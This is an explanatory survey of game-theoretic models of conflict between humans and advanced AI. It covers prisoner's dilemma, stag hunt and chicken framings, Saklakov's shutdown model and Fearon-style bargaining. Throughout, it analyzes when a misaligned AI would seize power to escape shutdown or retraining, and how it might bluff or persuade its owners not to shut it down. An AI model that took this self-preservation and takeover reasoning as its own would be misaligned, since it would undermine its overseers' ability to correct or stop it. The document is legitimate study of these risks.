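# Game-theoretic models of conflict between humans and advanced AI, and the advantage of the more capable side

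## The game theory that the models use

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists and political scientists have used it since the mid-twentieth century to study bargaining, arms races and war. More recently, a few philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have applied it to hypothetical conflicts between humans and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They want to know when the two sides would fight, when they would make a deal instead, and which side would do better.

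The models are motivated by concern about misalignment, which occurs when an AI system has goals that differ from those the humans concerned want it to have. Developers train modern systems by rewarding certain behaviour rather than by writing in goals directly, so a system may end up pursuing something they never had in mind. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law article built around a game-theoretic model, gives the example of a program that learned to steer a boat in a video game. Its designers rewarded it for hitting balloons along the race course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon hitting balloons instead of finishing the race. That failure was harmless, but the owner of a far more capable misaligned system would want to switch it off or retrain it, and either would prevent the system from reaching its goal.

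Capability here means how well an agent achieves its goals across many tasks, including planning, persuasion and technical work. The more capable side often wins, but in some of the models extra capability makes no difference, and in a few it hurts the side that has it.

### Three small games

In a game, each player chooses from a set of strategies, which are plans of action. In the simplest games, a strategy is a single move. Each combination of the players' strategies leads to an outcome, and each player assigns that outcome a number, called a payoff, which is higher the more the player wants the outcome. Payoffs can reflect any goal a player has, not just money or self-interest.

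The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, the police hold two accomplices, A and B, in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both talk, each serves five. If only one talks, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and talking counts as defecting. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's payoff first in each entry.

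| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Defecting is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning a strategy that is best for a player whatever the other does. The same holds for B, so both defect and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own.

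Only the order of the payoffs matters for this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) adds that each player needs to know only their own payoffs for the argument to work. A player who could perfectly predict the opponent's move would still make the same choice. Applied to conflict, the game describes two sides that both prefer peace to war but each do better by attacking, whatever the other does.

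The stag hunt comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together. A rabbit runs past, and either hunter could catch it alone, but the stag would then escape.

| Stag hunt | B hunts stag | B takes rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A takes rabbit | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, each hunter does best by matching the other's choice, so neither has a dominant strategy. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, a good one in which both hunt the stag and a poor one in which both take the rabbit. W. W. Norton gives the example of two states with troops on a shared border. Both would like to pull back to avoid an accident, but neither wants to be the only one to do it. The stag hunt models conflicts that arise from a lack of trust, even though nobody wants to attack.

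If the numbers in the table measure how much the players value each outcome, and not just how they rank them, A can calculate how likely B must be to hunt the stag for it to be A's better choice too. Let *p* be the chance that B hunts the stag. Hunting the stag then gives A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Taking the rabbit gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so A should hunt the stag only if B is more likely than not to do the same. Other payoffs would change this threshold.

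The calculation also gives an example of a mixed strategy, which is a rule that picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If both hunters choose by tossing a fair coin, neither can gain by doing anything else, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. Each hunter gets 2.5 on average, compared with the 4 each would get if they hunted together. In other games randomizing helps, because a predictable player is easy to beat.

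In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses face. If neither swerves, they crash.

| Chicken | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A drives on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Chicken has the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma, except that the two worst outcomes are swapped. As a result, neither driver has a dominant strategy, and each wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Chicken is used to model contests, such as nuclear crises, in which each side hopes the other will back down and both dread what happens if neither does.

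Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory of conflict, point out that fear triggers aggression in the stag hunt, while a lack of fear triggers it in chicken. A show of toughness can therefore start a war in the stag hunt and prevent one in chicken. Advice that humans should look strong or harmless to an AI system thus rests on an assumption about which of these games they would be playing.

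None of the three games lets the players negotiate. A bargain is an agreement on who gets what, and it depends on the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they reach no bargain. Suppose a dealer has offered someone 8,000 for their car, and another buyer could get an equally good car elsewhere for 10,000. Any price between those two figures leaves both the seller and this buyer better off than walking away. The two figures don't determine the exact price, but a better offer from the dealer would help the seller even if the dealer never bought the car. In models of war, Baliga and Sjöström explain, the disagreement outcome is the war itself, so what each side can demand depends on what it could expect from fighting.

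### From nuclear strategy to AI

Much of this theory developed around military planning. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked at the RAND Corporation, which had hired mathematicians after the Second World War to think about strategy. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma one hundred times in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that the players did not defect every time, although the Nash equilibrium was to do so. John Nash replied that a hundred rounds with the same partner are a different game from one round. Players who will meet again can reward and punish each other, so a model of a single clash may produce different results from a model of a long relationship.

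Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) applied game theory to threats and bargaining. Schelling argued that adversaries have both shared and conflicting interests. Both sides gain if they avoid a war, but each wants the larger share of what peace preserves. An aggressive move may win one side that larger share if the other gives way, but it risks a war if the other does not.

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon argued that two sides wanting the same territory does not by itself explain why they fight, because war destroys things they could have divided between them. Something must also have kept them from a settlement. In Baliga and Sjöström's summary of this approach, the obstacles are strategic behaviour, which can wreck negotiations, and the difficulty of enforcing a peace agreement.

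Writers on AI started instead from what a goal-directed machine would pursue. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that self-improving systems with very different goals would nearly all tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. This explains why a machine with no hostility to anyone might still come into conflict with people, but not whether it would choose to fight. On that question, Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of it, has less reason to try than one that is sure to win. Its choice depends on how it values cooperation compared with both a successful attack and a failed one.

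Formal models with humans on one side and AI on the other came later still. Salib and Goldstein, whose article circulated in draft from 2024, say theirs is the first they know of. Each side chooses whether to attack the other or leave it alone, and by default the game is a prisoner's dilemma. They note that the situation could also be modeled as a stag hunt or as chicken, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of the three to escape. This makes it a demanding test of proposed remedies, but weaker evidence about which game humans and AI would actually play. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* instead uses Fearon's approach and asks which of the usual causes of failed bargaining would be present between humans and AI.

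Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, analyzes when a self-interested AI would seize power and when it would keep cooperating, considering only the AI's side of the decision. The paper models this decision as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a changing environment, and includes the possibility that the agent is shut down.

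### Treating humanity and AI as single players

Most of these models have two players, "humans" and "AI", each with goals. Salib and Goldstein say that an AI has a goal only in the sense that its actions tend to bring about some states of the world and not others. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense. The models don't need to assume that the AI has consciousness or feelings, and it could be a dangerous opponent without either.

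It is less obvious that many AI systems would act as one. Salib and Goldstein argue that one system might run as millions of copies, which would behave like a single decision-maker if they had identical goals and could coordinate. Goldstein allows for looser arrangements, from one very powerful agent to a union, a corporation or even a government formed by AIs that differ from each other. Such a body could grow in stages, with AI workers first striking against a company that employs them, then pooling money for research, then setting up schemes of mutual protection, and finally collecting taxes. Goldstein argues that the structure of the game matters more than the make-up of the players, which is reasonable as long as the AIs stay united under pressure. If humans could split them by offering some of them a separate deal, a two-player model would leave out one of the main moves available.

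Humans cooperate even less well in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper with no AI player. It models the United States and China racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the work people do. In the simplest version, the race is a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

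A single AI company's interests can also differ from everyone else's. Salib and Goldstein observe that a company that shuts down a misaligned system keeps the benefit, while the public shares the risk that the system fights back. A company may therefore attack in cases where humanity, acting as a single player, would not, because humanity would weigh the risk to everyone.

Salib and Goldstein argue, however, that law leads people to act together. An AI system is its owner's property, and courts, police and, if necessary, soldiers would back an owner whose system resisted being switched off. Researchers who study war similarly treat each state as a single actor, and Baliga and Sjöström list "two unitary actors" among the assumptions of their survey that other researchers have relaxed. This simplification is safest where the conflict is open and the sides are clear, and much less safe where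 an AI could offer one government or company something at the expense of the rest.

### Why the models concern a middle range of power

Strategy matters only when both sides have something to gain and something to lose. Salib and Goldstein use this test to sort AI systems into low, moderate and high power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system even if its goals conflict sharply with theirs. Their example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and could turn off at once. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity, and might need nothing from people and run no risk in attacking them. Goldstein compares this case to a person stepping on an ant-hill. As the gap in strength widens, what the stronger side could lose in a conflict shrinks towards nothing, and there is no longer a strategic problem to model.

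Moderate power is the wide range in between. A system in this range has some chance of escaping human control or ending it, but an all-out fight could go badly for it. Shulman's comparison then depends on the AI's chance of success. Suppose an AI values a successful attack at 10, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 6. It does better on average by attacking only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If the value of cooperation rises to 9, the chance must be above 90 per cent. Shulman therefore advised building systems whose demands can be met with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by winning. An AI certain of victory would still attack in both cases, since 10 is more than 9.

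Power in this sense is different from intelligence. Salib and Goldstein note that a system less clever than a person can still copy itself and work around the clock, which may make it a serious opponent. A system much cleverer than any person might have only moderate power if it still gained from human work. They expect moderate-power systems to be the most common kind in the short and medium term. The models' relevance depends heavily on that forecast. If capability rose quickly enough, AI might soon pass beyond moderate power, and the models are of little use for analyzing that case, which is the one many people fear most.

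### The separate advantages of a more capable side

"More capable" can refer to several advantages, which have different effects in the models. Two of them concern the fight itself. A side may be more likely to win, or it may suffer smaller losses from fighting, and it can have either advantage without the other. For example, an AI might be likely to win a war that wrecked the data centres it runs on, in which case it would gain much less from its strength than its chance of victory suggests.

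Other advantages affect how a bargain is divided. It helps a side to be able to wait for better terms, or to make and answer offers faster than its opponent. It also helps to have a good disagreement point, which is what a side would get if bargaining failed, and arms are only one way to get one. Humans who could manage without an AI's labour would have a good disagreement point, as would an AI that could keep its own machines running without human help.

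Information gives a side two further advantages, which people easily confuse. They are prediction, or foreseeing what the opponent will do, and opacity, or being hard for the opponent to predict. An AI that had read everything its developers wrote might predict them well but still be easy for them to predict if they could run a copy of it and watch what it did.

The last advantage is the ability to commit, which means making a promise or threat that the player cannot later abandon. Intelligence does not automatically bring this ability, because others may not believe a player who is clever enough to get out of any promise.

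## When attacking first pays

A side has a reason to strike first when it expects to do better by attacking than by leaving its opponent alone. Salib and Goldstein compare these two options for humans and AI under present law. They call the situation the "state of nature", a phrase political philosophers use for life without a government. Courts and police would still exist, but an AI system would have no legal rights, so the law would not protect it from its owner.

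### The state-of-nature game

Each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack is anything that keeps the AI from pursuing its goals, including shutting it down, retraining it or placing it under total control. An AI attack is any strategy that might keep humans from pursuing theirs, such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon. Software companies routinely retire old versions of their products, and a company that did this to a misaligned AI would be attacking it in the model's sense.

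The company would have good commercial reasons to replace the AI. As Salib and Goldstein point out, an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The company owns all of the AI's time and earnings, so it loses whatever the AI uses for its own goals. The AI, in turn, would see computing power used for human goals as wasted.

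Both sides also have a reason to make an attack permanent. An AI that killed one chief executive to prevent a shutdown would face reprisals from a much larger group of people, and humans who disabled an AI only for a while could expect it to hit back. Salib and Goldstein therefore treat an attack as an attempt to disempower the other side for good and to take everything that survives. They give the game these payoffs, with the AI's first in each entry:

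| State of nature | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 3,000 by ignoring them and 5,000 by attacking. If humans attack, it gets nothing by ignoring them and 1,000 by attacking too. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack. Together they get 2,000, when they would have gotten 6,000 if neither had attacked.

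The table shows two reasons to attack. One is profit, since a side gains an extra 2,000 by attacking a peaceful opponent. The other is protection, since a side that is going to be attacked anyway ends up 1,000 better off by attacking too. A conflict can involve either reason alone, and the two have different remedies.

Salib and Goldstein base their numbers on four assumptions:

1. A successful attack is valuable, because the winner can use resources that the loser would have consumed.
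2. Attacks are costly. They use up weapons, destroy some of what the attacker hoped to seize, and expose the attacker to a counterattack.
3. Offence has the advantage, so it is better to attack than to be caught defending.
4. A war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack does.

The two sides in this table are equally strong, but they still go to war. If the AI became more capable and could expect 6,000 instead of 5,000 from a lone attack, the prediction would stay the same, because attacking was already its best move.

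### Changing the numbers

The four assumptions do not guarantee a prisoner's dilemma. A lone attacker must also end up with more than it would have in peace, and that depends on how much the attack destroys. In the table, the peaceful world is worth 6,000, and a lone attack destroys 1,000 and leaves the attacker with the other 5,000. Since each side has half of the total in peace, a side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent only if the attack destroys less than half. Salib and Goldstein also try a payoff of 3,999 for the lone attacker, which means about a third of the total is lost, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

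They don't give numbers for the stag hunt or chicken, but small changes to their table produce both. Suppose a lone attack destroys 3,500, so that the attacker gets only 2,500. Neither side then gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, because peace brings 3,000. But a side under attack still does better by attacking, which brings 1,000, than by ignoring, which brings nothing. This game is a stag hunt, and it has one Nash equilibrium in which both sides attack and another in which both ignore.

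Which of the two happens depends on trust. Let *q* be the chance that the other side will stay peaceful. Attacking then gives an average of 2,500*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), and ignoring gives 3,000*q*. These averages are equal when *q* is two thirds. Neither side wants a war in this version, but each will start one if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is more than one in three.

In a game of chicken, the lone attacker's payoff can stay at 5,000, but mutual war is the worst result for both sides. Suppose each side gets nothing if both attack, while the victim of a lone attack gets 1,000. These payoffs would fit a case where humans could survive a loss of control but not an all-out war. Attacking is then profitable if the other side holds back, but it gives no protection if the other side attacks. In the two pure-strategy equilibria, one side attacks and the other does not. In the mixed-strategy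 equilibrium, each side attacks with a probability of two thirds, so both attack with a probability of four ninths.

| Game | Both attack | Lone attacker, victim | Both ignore | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1,000 each | 5,000, 0 | 3,000 each | Both attack |
| Stag hunt | 1,000 each | 2,500, 0 | 3,000 each | War or peace, depending on trust |
| Chicken | 0 each | 5,000, 1,000 | 3,000 each | One attacks and the other gives way, or both take their chances |

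The two sides may also have different payoffs. An AI might depend on power stations and chip factories that its own attack would wreck, so it would get only 2,500 if it alone attacked. Humans could still get 5,000 by shutting it down. The AI would leave peaceful humans alone, but humans do better by attacking no matter what the AI does. The AI can predict this, so it attacks too, to get 1,000 instead of nothing, and the result is the same war as before. In this model, making an AI dependent on people therefore keeps the peace only if humans also have something to lose by shutting it down.

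### An AI that may be shut down

Salib and Goldstein choose their payoffs directly. Saklakov instead calculates the AI's payoffs from a few simpler quantities. Time passes in steps, and the AI earns a reward in each step that it keeps running. For simplicity, let the reward be 1. Three other numbers determine what the AI does:

- The discount factor, γ (gamma), measures patience. A reward one step away is worth γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away is worth γ² times as much, and so on.
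- The shutdown chance, *p*, is the probability in each step that humans turn the AI off for good.
- The cost of confrontation, *C*, is what the AI loses by fighting, which it pays once.

If the AI cooperates, it receives a reward of 1 in the first step. The second step adds γ(1 − *p*), because the AI has a 1 − *p* chance of still running and the reward is discounted by a factor of γ. The third step adds γ²(1 − *p*)², and the series sums to 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

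Saklakov assumes that the AI always wins if it confronts humans. It loses *C* and earns no reward in the step when it fights, then earns 1 in every step after that, with no risk of shutdown. Confrontation is therefore worth γ / (1 − γ) − *C* to the AI.

Confrontation pays when the second amount is larger than the first, which means that *C* must be below a threshold:

*C*\* = γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

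Suppose an AI has a discount factor of 0.99 and faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step. A future free of shutdown is worth 0.99 / 0.01, or 99, and cooperation is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9801), or about 50.25. The difference is 48.75, so the AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to escape the risk of shutdown, but it would stay peaceful if fighting meant giving up 50.

For a less patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is only about 3.74, even though Saklakov raises the chance of shutdown to 10 per cent per step. This AI would fight at a cost of 3 but not at a cost of 4. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 never gains by fighting, because it cares too little about the future to give up even the current step's reward.

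Patience matters because shutdown is almost certain in the long run. If the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent per step, the AI has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred steps. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the value of cooperating levels off at 100, while the value of a secure future grows without limit. A sufficiently patient AI would therefore accept any finite loss to remove even a tiny risk. This patience is part of the AI's preferences, not its capability.

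Saklakov concludes that a misaligned AI will almost always have an incentive to confront humans, drawing on a theorem by Turner and colleagues that the best plan for most possible goals avoids shutdown. The thresholds support a weaker conclusion, since even the patient AI in the example does not attack once the cost of fighting exceeds 48.75. Avoiding shutdown also need not involve a fight. In the model, taking control is the AI's only way to be safe, but a real AI might make itself too useful to turn off or persuade its owners not to shut it down.

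### Trust or preempt

Saklakov then gives humans a choice as well. They can trust the AI and let it run, or preempt it by trying to shut it down. The AI can cooperate or fight. Humans do best when they trust an AI that cooperates. If they shut down an AI that would have cooperated, they lose its services, but if they trust one that fights, the result is a catastrophe.

Trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium if the AI would lose by confronting humans who trust it. If it would gain or break even, humans who understand its incentives will not trust it, and Saklakov shows that no peaceful equilibrium exists. Humans may also misjudge an AI that prefers peace and attack it. Checking their judgment could be hard because, as Saklakov notes, calculating the best plan for a complex system may take more computing power than anyone has.

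A weakness of this result is that the AI's gain from fighting depends on the chance of shutdown, *p*, which Saklakov keeps fixed even when humans choose to trust the AI. If trusting the AI meant never shutting it down, *p* would be zero and cooperation would be worth 1 / (1 − γ), exactly 1 more than a secure future after a takeover. The AI would then lose 1 + *C* by fighting, however patient it was, so peace would be an equilibrium. Because a takeover brings this AI only safety from shutdown and no new resources, the game would be a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

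The pessimistic result holds if shutdowns continue under trust, which is plausible. A company may be happy with a system and still replace it with a newer one. For an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 that would lose nothing in carrying out a takeover, the chance of shutdown would have to be below about 1 in 10,000 per step to remove the incentive to attack first. If carrying out the takeover meant losing 10 units of payoff, about 1 in 800 would be low enough. Humans would also need a way to convince the AI that the chance was that low.

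### When the AI might lose

Saklakov's paper does not include a chance of failure, but no AI of moderate power could be sure of winning. To add one, let *s* be the chance that the takeover succeeds, and suppose that an AI that fails gets nothing afterwards. Fighting is then worth *s* × γ / (1 − γ) − *C*. In the main example, a secure future is worth 99 and cooperation is worth 50.25, so the AI should fight only if *s* is greater than (50.25 + *C*) / 99. This threshold is about 51 per cent if *C* is 0 and about 61 per cent if *C* is 10.

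The next table gives the chance of success that an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would need before fighting was worthwhile.

| Shutdown chance per step | No cost | Cost of 10 | Cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | Never fights | Never fights |
| 1% | 51% | 61% | 81% |
| 5% | 17% | 27% | 47% |

In this version, capability affects both the chance of winning and how much fighting reduces a side's payoff. Suppose an AI faces a 1 per cent chance of being shut down and has a 55 per cent chance of winning a fight that would reduce its payoff by 10. It stays peaceful. If it learns to take over without damaging the machines it runs on, that reduction may fall to zero, and it would then fight even though its chance of winning is no higher.

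Human behaviour matters at least as much. If nervous humans raise the chance of shutdown from 1 to 5 per cent per step, the minimum chance of success at which an AI with no costs would fight falls from 51 to 17 per cent. A weak AI under constant threat can therefore be more dangerous than a strong one that people leave alone. A more patient AI would also fight at lower odds. With a discount factor of 0.9999 and a 1 per cent shutdown chance per step, an AI with no costs would fight for a 1 per cent chance of success. It values the distant future almost as much as the present, and it would almost certainly be shut down eventually if it did not fight.

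Salib and Goldstein argue that even an unreliable off-switch would help to deter an AI from attacking. In the example with a 1 per cent shutdown chance, a switch that stopped half of all takeover attempts would hold the AI's chance of success at 50 per cent or less, just too low to make fighting worthwhile. The switch gives the AI a reason to fight only if humans might use it when the AI has done nothing.

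Salib and Goldstein also suggest threatening things that an AI values more than people do. An emergency system that crippled the production of advanced AI chips might be a severe loss to an AI but only a moderate one to humans, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. They compare this to second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike breaks even. If only the prize and the retaliation count, this happens when the chance of success times the prize equals the chance of failure times the damage from retaliation. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying the enemy's weapons would need a prize worth at least a ninth of that damage. The paper is about the race between rival developers of AGI, where it finds that retaliation is no deterrent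 because the winner would dominate so completely that the loser could not hit back. Waiting would not make a developer safer either, since a rival could cause the same disaster. The same reasoning suggests that human threats would deter an AI only if humans could still carry them out after its attack had begun.

All these thresholds assume that the AI cares only about its average reward. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AIs to value extra resources less the more they have. Such an AI would take a certain 40 dollars over a 50% chance of 100, and it would prefer a modest payment it was likely to receive to a rebellion that was less likely to succeed.

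A formula from *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference risk aversion could make. It gives the value of an amount *x* as −*e*^(−α*x*), where a larger α (alpha) means a stronger dislike of risk. Suppose an AI can have 50 units for certain or gamble on getting 99 or nothing. An AI that is indifferent to risk gambles if its chance of winning is above 51 per cent. With α at 0.01 it needs a 63 per cent chance, and with α at 0.05 it needs a 92 per cent chance.

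Dhoot and colleagues tried to train this attitude into four language models, two Qwen and two Gemma. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent and trained each model to respond as it would if a description were in its prompt. They then had the models choose between gambles. One option offered a good chance of a moderate payoff, and another, representing rebellion, offered a lower chance of a much larger payoff.

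On questions in unfamiliar formats, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models that had trained on the standard questions. The Gemma models did no better than these, and the larger one turned down gambles it should have taken. All four models also became more inclined towards immediate rewards, which in Saklakov's model would give them less reason to fight. However, the choices involved imaginary money, so the results are only weak evidence about what a capable AI would do with a real chance to take control.

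### Doubts about the payoffs, the players and the single round

In response to the objection that their numbers are invented, Salib and Goldstein say that only the relationship between the numbers matters. That is true within the prisoner's dilemma, but the evidence for that relationship is thin. In their table, the case for a profitable attack depends on whether a war between humans and AI would destroy more or less than half of what the winner wanted, which nobody knows.

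*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a broader version of the objection. It argues that power-seeking agents with conflicting goals are common in nature and usually end up helping, avoiding or ignoring each other, and that there is no reason to expect anything different between humans and AGI. One possible reason is that an attack in Salib and Goldstein's model is an attempt to eliminate the other side permanently in a single move, which most rivals in nature cannot do. Their coexistence is therefore poor evidence about how rivals with that ability would behave.

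Replacing "humanity" with a single AI company changes the payoffs too. A new AI might run only on its developer's machines, and the developer might lose its main product and its lead over competitors if it shut the AI down. If a lone attack were worth 2,500 to each side, they would be in a stag hunt and could stay at peace. Suppose the AI then found somewhere else to run, and its payoff from a lone attack rose to 4,500. Attacking would become its dominant strategy, and the developer, expecting this, would attack as well, even though it had no more to gain from a fight than before.

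Saklakov conjectures that if there are several AIs, a single one with an incentive to seize power could draw the rest into a conflict, but offers no proof. One AI might attack humans early just to get ahead of another. If there are several human groups, one of them could offer an AI rewards for its loyalty against the others.

Salib and Goldstein's basic game also has only one round. The punishments that support cooperation in repeated games would work badly here, since the loser of a successful attack cannot punish the attacker. Repetition can still help by making peace more valuable, and Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs legal rights to trade relies on this.

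Saklakov's model runs for many steps, but the AI effectively makes one choice, whether to fight immediately or never. Waiting brings no advantage because the odds of winning and the losses from fighting never change. An AI whose odds were improving might do better to cooperate for now and attack later, and humans who realized this would have a reason to act first.

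## Disagreement about who would win

The players in the games above can only attack or hold back, but real opponents can also negotiate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why they sometimes fail to reach a deal even though both know beforehand that war will be costly.

In Fearon's example, two people can share 100 dollars if they agree on a split. If they go to war instead, each pays 20 dollars and has an even chance of winning the 100. War is therefore worth an average of 30 dollars to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 30 dollars.

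### The bargaining model of war

Goldstein applies a version of this model to humans and AI. The two sides must divide resources worth 1 in total. If they go to war, the AI wins with probability *p*, and the war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources. The winner takes the rest, so the expected value of war is *p*(1 − *d*) for the AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) for humans.

The AI will reject any share smaller than *p*(1 − *d*). Humans will fight rather than let the AI have more than 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Both sides prefer any division between these two limits to fighting, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, war is worth 0.4 to each side, so the AI's share can range from 0.4 to 0.6.

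The width of the range equals *d*, whatever the AI's chance of winning. If *p* rises to 0.9, the range moves up to between 0.72 and 0.92 but is no narrower. A stronger AI gets a better deal, and humans still prefer that deal to a war they would probably lose. As long as both sides know how strong the AI is, its strength alone gives them no reason to fight.

The model assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide what they are fighting over. The second assumption looks doubtful for something like a throne, which only one person can occupy. Fearon replies that opponents can usually add a payment, link the dispute to another one or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts.

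### How much disagreement a deal can survive

Now suppose that the two sides have different estimates of the AI's chance of winning. Let *a* be the AI's own estimate and *h* the humans' estimate. The AI demands at least *a*(1 − *d*), and humans will concede at most 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*). The bargaining range disappears when the demand is larger than the concession, which happens when

*a* − *h* > *d* / (1 − *d*)

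If both sides know that a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, they can reach a deal only if their estimates of the AI's chance of winning differ by no more than 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Suppose each side thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning. The AI then puts its own chance at 0.6 and humans put the AI's chance at 0.4, a gap of 0.2. The AI wants at least 0.48 of the resources and humans will give up to 0.52, so they can still reach a deal. If each side thinks its chance is 65 per cent, the gap is 0.3. The AI then wants at least 0.52 and humans will give no more than 0.48, so they fight.

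| Fraction the war would destroy | Largest gap between estimates that leaves room for a deal |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 11 percentage points |
| 20% | 25 percentage points |
| 30% | 43 percentage points |
| 50% or more | Any gap |

The more destructive a war would be, the more the two sides can disagree about who would win and still reach a deal. If an AI learned to seize computers and power stations without damaging them, *d* would fall, and a smaller misjudgement would be enough to start a war.

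### Why rational opponents might disagree

Fearon considers three explanations for how two seemingly rational sides could both expect to win. Emotion may distort their judgement, they may reason differently about a complicated situation, or each may have private information, which the other side cannot check. He accepts only the third as fully rational, following the economist John Harsanyi's argument that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. Private information is a sufficient explanation only if something stops the two sides from sharing it honestly. Otherwise they could compare what they know, agree on the odds and make a deal.

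That obstacle is the bargaining itself, because a side that seems stronger gets a larger share. A weak side therefore has a reason to bluff, and its opponent has a reason to ignore whatever it says. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's leaders had expected "some blustering" from St Petersburg and took little notice.

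A strong side may have the opposite problem. Fearon recounts that before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It would have accepted a compromise, but the Russians had no reason to believe its claims about the army's quality, and revealing its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. If the Russians put their chance at 95 per cent, then in the model above a deal would have been possible despite the 45-point gap only if both sides expected the war to destroy at least 31 per cent of what was at stake.

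Baliga and Sjöström present a theorem about how much war this problem makes unavoidable. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI is strong, and that it would win a war with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.3 if weak. Only the AI knows which it is. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

1. A strong AI expects 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7, from a war, so humans must offer it at least 0.7 to be sure of peace.
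2. A weak AI can claim to be strong and collect the same 0.7. Humans would then always be left with 0.3.
3. By attacking at once, humans would get 0.5 on average, because the AI is probably weak. They therefore refuse to pay every AI as if it were strong.
4. To stop weak AIs from making false claims, a claim to be strong must carry a risk of war. With these numbers, a strong AI must end up fighting at least five times in nine, which makes the overall chance of war at least 11 per cent.

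No mediator or negotiating procedure can do better, even if both sides would keep any agreement they signed. Larger losses from war can solve the problem. If each side lost 0.2 in a war, humans would get 0.4 by attacking and could keep the same 0.4 while giving every AI enough to stay peaceful.

The uncertainty helps a weak AI and hurts a strong one. If humans knew that an AI was weak, it could get no more than 0.4 in a deal. In the arrangement with the least fighting, it gets about 0.42, because humans have to offer it more to keep it from posing as strong. If humans knew that an AI was strong, it could get between 0.7 and 0.9, but in this arrangement it gets only 0.7 on average, the same as it would from a war.

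The theorem assumes that the AI cannot prove its strength, which is easier to accept for some abilities than for others. An AI could prove that it was good at mathematics by solving a problem too hard for a weaker system. Proving that it could shut down a power grid would be harder, since a convincing demonstration might be an act of war, and a milder one might show the defenders which flaw to repair. The assumption also matters less if the AI keeps secret how much it would lose by fighting, rather than how likely it is to win. Baliga and Sjöström show that a mediator can then guarantee peace by proposing shares equal to each side's chance of victory, since neither side could expect to do better by bearing the losses of a war.

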